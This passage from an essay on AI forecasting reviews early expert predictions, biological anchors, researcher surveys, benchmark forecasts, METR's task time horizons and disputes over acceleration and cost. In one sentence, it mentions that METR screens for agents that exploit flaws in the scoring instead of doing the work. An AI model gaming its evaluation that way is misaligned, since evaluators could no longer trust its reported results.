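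Data on household adoption give him some support. ITIF notes that the share of American homes with a radio rose from 10% in 1925 to 68% a decade later, and that television reached half of homes within eight years. Home robots went on sale in 2002 and consumer 3D printers in 2010, but neither came close to reaching half of homes within a decade. This slow spread is more striking because households today are richer and can afford new products sooner. But ITIF chose these examples, and it acknowledges that mobile phones and social media spread quickly.

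Productivity growth, a broader measure of technological progress, has been weak for much of the period since 1970. Computing could improve exponentially without raising productivity growth much. Suppose a household spends 2% of its income on computing. If the price halves, the household saves 1% of its income. The next halving saves only 0.5%, and even free computers would save no more than 2%. Larger gains have to come from new uses. Economic statistics capture some of these poorly, including free maps and video calls.

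Gordon's evidence is therefore compatible with Moore's law, because transistor counts are good evidence of what chips can do but productivity and household life are better evidence of how much difference they have made. Solar power has gone further than chips towards changing the system it is part of. It met 27% of the growth in world energy demand in 2025, more than any other source, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026).

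### The trends that never started

Moore's law and the solar power trend are famous because they lasted, so they are weak evidence of how often trends last. The hindcasting studies are better evidence because they cover many obscure products. But their samples also overrepresent successes, because a product usually has to sell for years before anyone can assemble a long record of its cost.

Farmer and Lafond narrowed their sample of 66 technologies further by dropping 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, maize and nuclear power. They based this decision on each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their results are good evidence that an established fall in cost tends to continue, but they do not show how likely a new technology's cost is to start falling. Way and colleagues say that the costs of the vast majority of technologies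 have stayed roughly constant after inflation. One example is capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, which is no cheaper after 50 years of commercial use.

Rapid construction alone is not enough to identify the exceptions. In the 1970s nuclear power grew about as fast as solar has in recent decades, but its costs rose and its growth stopped. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. At that time, neither had a cost record that anyone could have used to forecast that solar would become cheaper.

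## Expert predictions about AI since the 1950s

AI researchers have erred in both directions, unlike official solar forecasters, who erred in the same direction for decades. The researchers' most famous forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s were decades too optimistic, but since about 2021 most forecasts of how well AI would do on tests have been too low.

### The first forecasts

In a 1957 talk, published the next year with Allen Newell, AI pioneer Herbert Simon declared that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". Simon and Newell expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, compose music that critics took seriously, and discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which was 40 years after the talk instead of ten, a slip ratio of 4. The theorem also took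 decades, though mathematicians could disagree about which proof should count as the first.

Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many forecasts from this period to their original sources. The table includes several by I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, and Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome |
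|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, or 30 at the outside | Not built by 1989 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years | Not by 1980 |
| Minsky | 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Not by his death in 2016 |
| Good | 1962 | Machines take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978 | Did not happen |
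| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Not by 1997 |
| Good | 1970 | A machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years | Not built by 2004 |

Good expected to wait about 20 years in 1959, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970.

Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate how extreme some of these forecasts were. They most often quote Simon's 1960 remark, but in the same passage Simon predicted that people would keep many jobs that involved rough physical surroundings, unusual problems or dealing with others face to face, because machines would have less of an advantage there. His forecast about employment was therefore quite moderate, though he was wrong to claim that machines would be technically capable of all the work.

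A more extreme quotation is probably unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied it, other researchers complained of invented quotations, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Minsky later said that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who estimated that it would take four to 400 years.

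The field as a whole was more cautious than its famous researchers. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% correctly expected them to take more than 50.

Muehlhauser found that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards talked about human-level AI as something they might see soon. The boom of the early 1980s mostly involved expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. The record therefore contains one period of very bad forecasts about human-level AI and does not support the common claim that researchers have promised it every decade since.

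In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used 95 dated predictions to test another common claim, that experts always predict AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Over a third of the predictions fell in that range, but most did not. Experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Such collections are not very representative, however. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

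### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when transformative AI would arrive. She estimated a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to a summary in Scott Alexander's newsletter, Astral Codex Ten.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using several comparisons with living things that she called biological anchors. Some started from the computing capacity of the human brain, with different assumptions about how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another used the total computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted and combined these estimates, then projected how much computation developers could afford each year, given their spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of their algorithms.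 Transformative AI would become possible once they could afford the amount required.

Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 calculations. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, describes the distance Cotra's model had to cover as about twelve factors of ten. If effective computation (the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait is roughly

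years = 12 ÷ log₁₀ *g*

Cotra's inputs implied growth of 3.6 times a year, which gives a wait of 12 ÷ 0.556 = 21.6 years. In 2025, John Crox reviewed a later version of the model using data from the research group Epoch AI and found that growth was actually 10.7 times a year, which gives a wait of 12 ÷ 1.029 = 11.7 years. The full models let growth rates change over time, so their dates differ somewhat from these, but Crox's corrected version also puts AGI at around 2030.

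Most of the error came from one input, Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year. Their efficiency actually tripled each year. Correcting this alone raises *g* to about 8.3 and cuts the wait to 13 years. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered this rate because she expected slower progress on a broad goal than on a narrow test. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

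*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes that the rest of the model was sound, arguing that the computation required for AGI was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Until AGI arrives, nobody can settle this dispute or count the corrected date of 2030 as a success for the method. That date agrees with many other current forecasts, but they could all be wrong.

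A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's forecast, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had only one suitable study to work from, which left her little choice. But she could have reached a different date by changing other parts of the model, as she did in 2022 when she changed about five of them and moved her median to about 2040. This is not evidence of her motives.

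### Tests that improved faster than expected

Forecasts of test scores are much easier to check. In August 2021, professional forecasters competed to predict the best AI scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For June 2022, they predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. On MATH, AI had almost reached the score they had predicted for 2025.

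The contest covered four tests, and two results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. AI did worse than they predicted on only one test, which measured how well it resists deliberately altered images. In a larger tournament in 2022, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and AI specialists again underestimated AI's scores on both MATH and MMLU, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters also expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025.

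Test scores may be unusual in that forecasters underestimate them. Open Philanthropy analysed a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and found that forecasters again underestimated progress on tests but overestimated growth in computing, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has several times surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main question is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asks when machines could do every occupation.

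| Survey | Researchers | Every task (median) | Wait in years | Every occupation (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The median forecast for when AI could do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly identical questions, so a change of wording cannot explain the shift. It also sampled researchers at six conferences instead of two, which may account for part of the shift.

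The two questions ought to have similar answers, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Yet the median answers in 2023 were 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes the later date to the time businesses take to put a technology to use. But the question is about when machines *could be built* to do each job, so the answers shouldn't include that time. A likelier explanation is that many respondents had no settled view, and their answers depended on how the question was worded.

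The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst has to use judgement both to fit a curve to each set of three points and to combine the thousands of curves.

The surveys also ask about 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the forecasts in 2023, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 did well. They expected six milestones too early and six too late, and were right to the year about the history essay. The only milestone outside their 90% range was mastering the video game Angry Birds, which AI had still not done.

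The researchers surveyed in 2022 did much worse. By the time Alexander graded the forecasts, nine milestones had been reached, all earlier than the median forecast and eight outside the 90% range. Some had been reached before the survey began. For example, AI beat top poker professionals in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

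Alexander suspects that researchers predict whatever wait sounds reasonable, regardless of the year. He compares this with Platt's law, a joking rule that all forecasts put transformative AI about 30 years away. If respondents had followed such a habit exactly, their predicted dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The median milestone moved half that, three years. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because a wait of six or seven years happened to be about right for several milestones.

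### Mathematics

The largest errors were about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts again surveyed over 1,000 researchers. The researchers' median date for AI solving an unsolved problem like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

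In September 2026, AI solved an open problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

| Milestone | Forecasters | Forecast made | Median date | Date reached | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
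| Theorems worthy of a top journal | AI researchers | 2016 | 2066 | 2026 at the latest | 0.2 or less |
| Theorems worthy of a top journal | AI researchers | 2022 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest | 0.3 or less |
| Olympiad gold medal | Superforecasters | 2022 | 2035 | 2025 | 0.2 |
| Problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | AI researchers | 2024 | 2054 | 2026 | 0.06 |

A ratio of 0.06 means that the researchers expected to wait about 17 times as long as they did. The chess milestone that Simon and Newell forecast took four times as long as they expected.

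The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month, with superforecasters and members of the public answering the same questions. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted in August and September 2025, the experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Two solutions by November 2026, along with hundreds of lesser results, make 10% look much too low, though one solution alone would not have proved the panel wrong.

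Todd, a forecaster on the panel who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He says he expected AI to find it much harder to have new ideas than to solve difficult problems with known answers. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

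### Which forecasters did best

Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025, collected in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Most respondents were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. If enthusiasm made forecasts too high, this group's forecasts should have been too high.

| Measure | Level when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
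|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
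| Americans who call technology the main national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two tests have a second starting level because OpenAI announced a new model, o3, while the survey was open. This matters for FrontierMath, where the final forecast looks excellent. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3 scored 24% at the end of 2024, which was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. People who answered later could take o3's score into account.

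Forecasters instead overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. The median forecaster expected the score to rise 16 percentage points from o3's 72%, but it rose 9. Some had reasoned that companies were training their models specifically for this test, and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI finds both arguments sensible and isn't sure why the score stopped at 81%.

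The forecasters underestimated revenue most, predicting little more than half the actual figure, partly because they started from a number that was several months old. But even someone who started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and tripled it, the fastest growth that many considered, would have predicted only $19 billion. The forecasters overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three.

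People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate overall at forecasting AI test scores for one year than those who expected it later. Accurate forecasts of these scores do not show whose date for AGI to trust, because someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think the tests measure little of what AGI would need.

Todd compares how well different groups forecast AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months, a slip ratio of 1 to 3. In his account, the *AI 2027* scenario was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

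The company leaders look worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks prominent public claims. Of the five claims it had settled by August 2026, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true on time. The failures include predictions by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that it would soon write 90% of code, and by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five claims are a small sample, and the site selects the most prominent ones. It also counts a claim that comes true a few months late as a miss, whereas Todd gives some credit.

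Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters may not last either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked both groups when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Both groups predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks of about three and a half hours at the same success rate. Before the survey closed, a new model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

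### Why recent forecasts were too slow

Todd says he made errors because AI progress sped up in 2024 and he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. His approach was a reasonable hedge and would have worked well if progress had slowed.

Todd underestimated how quickly low scores would rise because he did not fully appreciate that, on an exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most other forecasters predicted even lower scores on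 both tests.

Todd's choice of questions makes forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress more than a broader list would. The five formal forecasts he scores concern two tests, the length of tasks AI can complete, the share of work done with AI, and company revenue. AI companies work directly on the first three. None of the five concerns robots, where Tesla's results have lagged its promises by years. Todd does mention that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

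Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, but Todd scored them in October, when they could already have proved too low but not yet too high. He thinks one of his own forecasts may turn out too high. He predicted that the leading AI companies would have yearly revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, and in July OpenAI and Anthropic together stood at $100 billion.

### The latest dates for AGI

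LEAP's most recent forecast of AGI comes from April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes LEAP's next survey, which covered catastrophes and other harms. The April and May survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of human professionals, as they performed in 2025, in every occupation that is not mainly physical. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

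The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

People often cite these figures without their condition. Treated as one person's forecast, the figures give an overall chance of AGI by 2050 of 80% × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. The experts' unconditional median is therefore around 2057. This date may be a little later than their date for AGI itself, since a majority of the panel also has to recognise it.

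Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much sooner. As of February 2026, they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In 2020, their median forecast was 50 years away. It has since shortened, although it moved two years later over the year to February 2026. To count as AGI in their forecast, a system must answer expert questions, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set, which is far less demanding than outperforming most professionals in every office job.

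## The length of tasks AI can complete

People who expect AGI soon often point to a chart from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. The chart plots the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take skilled people. This length, called the time horizon, has risen exponentially since 2019. *The New York Times* has compared the chart to Moore's law, but METR has to estimate each system's time horizon from test results, whereas engineers can count the transistors on a chip.

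### From test results to a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people who do it. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as they can. About four people usually attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

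METR then gives the same instructions to an AI agent, a language model equipped with software tools. Each agent attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores the attempts, and staff look for any in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which describes how the agent's chance of success, *p*, falls as the human time for a task, *t*, gets longer:

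ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂ *t*

A more capable agent has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. The left side of the equation is then ln 1, or zero, so log₂ *t* = *α* ÷ *β*. At 80%, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so log₂ *t* = (*α* − 1.39) ÷ *β*.

Suppose an agent has an *α* of 4.2 and a *β* of 0.6, with *t* in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes, and its 80% horizon is 2^4.69, or about 26 minutes.

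| Human time for the task | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 24% |

A two-hour horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

### From minutes to a working week

In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

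In early 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised its estimates. The table gives the revised figures. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who produced the biological anchors forecast, now works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
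| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The longest time horizon rose from one hour to about twelve in a year, doubling every three months or slightly longer. Whether this appears to be a lasting change depends on which models and tasks the estimate includes. METR calculated the doubling time for three periods using both task sets.

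| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of the speed-up comes from the change in tasks, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. But the doubling time also falls from row to row when measured with the old tasks, so the new tasks cannot account for all of the speed-up.

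METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a report in The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

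A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so going from one-hour tasks to month-long ones takes log₂ 167, or 7.4, doublings. That takes 52 months if each doubling takes seven months, or 30 if each takes four. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the slower trend reaches a month of work in mid-2029 and the faster one in August 2027. If the horizon was already 40 hours in November 2026, only two doublings remain, which would take 14 months at the old rate or about seven at the newest rate.

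Cotra's forecasts show how hard it has been to keep up with AI progress. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance it would exceed 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. In March she raised her forecast to over 100 hours. A horizon of one working week by November suggests that her first forecast was too low and her second too high, although METR changed the tasks again in between.

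### What a time horizon does not measure

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. They are cleaner than ordinary work because each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons were very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. In one test, on understanding videos, the time a task took people was a poor guide to whether AI could do it, so a time horizon meant little.

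Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people, rather than automatic tests, judge the whole work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's trend implies.

For its November update, METR added some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at this kind of work too, though METR has too few of these tasks to estimate a trend. Faisal reports that METR rated the newest Claude model, Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every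 model was clearly below it.

METR measures the length of a task by timing skilled people who have never seen the code before. Someone who works on a program every day might need 20 minutes to fix a bug that takes a newcomer two hours. A two-hour task therefore means two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer, and an AI with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

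A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs, and retrying has limited benefit. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, one attempt at each task gives 50% success overall, two give 58%, and further attempts can't raise the rate above 67%. Someone would also have to identify which attempts had worked.

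AI agents take longer to reach a given task length at higher reliability. For the agent in the example, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so it lags by 2.3 doublings, or about nine months if horizons double every four months. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of 38 seconds and a lag of about two and a half years. The 99% figures are only illustrative, because METR does not measure horizons at that level. Measuring them would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

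### Running out of tasks

The best models have nearly exhausted METR's older task set. Opus 4.6 solved, at least once, 14 of the set's 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The range for its time horizon runs from 5.3 hours to 66 because very few tasks remain that could distinguish a 20-hour model from a 60-hour one. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but METR mostly estimated how long they would take people. Even in the earlier set, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

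These problems affect the horizons more than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, so a forecast based on the trend would be off by about five months. The analysis could not show whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time.

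Doubling the horizon may take more improvement in ability at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI directly from the results, and found that difficulty barely increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. An AI could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nobody knows whether this holds for tasks longer than about 30 hours.

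Cotra suspects very long tasks may be easier than the trend implies. A team can plan a month-long project and work on the parts separately, but several people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. If most year-long projects are really collections of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to work through projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

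### A second measure of the same acceleration

Epoch AI tracks progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The index combines many tests using item-response theory, a method examiners use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same results. It covers more subjects than METR's tasks, but its units have no everyday meaning.

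The two measures are easy to compare because both come from similar calculations. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the time horizon is *α* ÷ *β*, which acts as an ability score. If that score rises at a constant rate, the horizon grows exponentially. If the score starts rising twice as fast, the horizon's doubling time halves.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, calculates that time horizons grew about tenfold a year from 2024, up from a little over threefold a year before, and that ECI began rising about twice as fast around the same time. Because both measures accelerated, METR's choice of tasks is unlikely to have created the acceleration. The shared acceleration is weaker evidence that AI progress sped up on every kind of task, since AI companies concentrate on problems whose answers a program can check, and such problems are also convenient to use as tests.

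The 2024 acceleration coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that only OpenAI's models began improving faster then. Anthropic's did so in late 2025, also by a factor of about two.

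METR studied that second acceleration in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. nostalgebraist suspects instead that it came from reinforcement learning, which had given OpenAI the same benefit a year earlier. If so, the acceleration was a single jump that each company made at a different time, and there is less reason to expect another. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

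A similar dispute concerns OpenAI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predict unfamiliar text from the company's own code after only the first stage of training. The models' measured error fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to enlarge this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the faster improvement is mostly catching up and should fade.

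### Does every exponential become an S-curve?

The most common objection to extending METR's trend line is that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts this but replies that we can't use it to predict when growth will level off. That might happen next month, or long after AI has surpassed people.

He lists forecasters who wrongly predicted that a trend was about to flatten. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon level off, and official projections made the same mistake about solar power. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's own data and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released was far above their curve. METR also rejects S-curves for its data because it has seen no slowing from which to estimate a ceiling.

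Alexander chose these examples to support his argument, and he includes one trend that did stop. Aircraft speed records rose through several generations of engine, then stalled at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. He argues that an engineer who knew the limits of the last type of engine and an economist who knew that nobody would pay for a better one could have predicted this. He therefore asks sceptics what will stop AI progress, and when.

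For people who have no such explanation he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted *T* years has this chance of lasting at least *t* more:

*T* ÷ (*T* + *t*)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes *T* seven years. The chance that the trend lasts another seven years is 7 ÷ 14, or 50%, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7 ÷ 9, or 22%.

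The answer depends heavily on the starting date. The faster trend, with a doubling time of about four months, began only around 2024, so *T* is two years and Lindy's law gives a 50% chance that the trend ends within the next two years. The law therefore supports the seven-month trend much more strongly than the four-month one, which most of the shortest timelines depend on. Lindy's law is also meant for people who know nothing about the cause of a trend, whereas a good deal is known about what AI progress costs.

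### The cost of longer tasks

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether AI completes longer tasks only because much more money is spent on them. A horizon measured without regard to cost could keep rising long after the AI had become more expensive than a person. He divided the cost of running an agent on a task by the hours a person would need, which gives an hourly rate comparable to a wage.

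Hourly costs rose steeply near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the total cost rose from about $10 to $240 for a task less than three times as long. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour, more than a human engineer, at its horizon of an hour and a half. Half the attempts fail at that length, so each success costs twice as much as each attempt. Ord thought there was moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially.

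Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion. It compared successive leading models, each at its own 50% horizon, and found that the AI's cost stayed near 3% of the human cost. Among tasks that models completed, longer ones cost no more relative to human labour than shorter ones.

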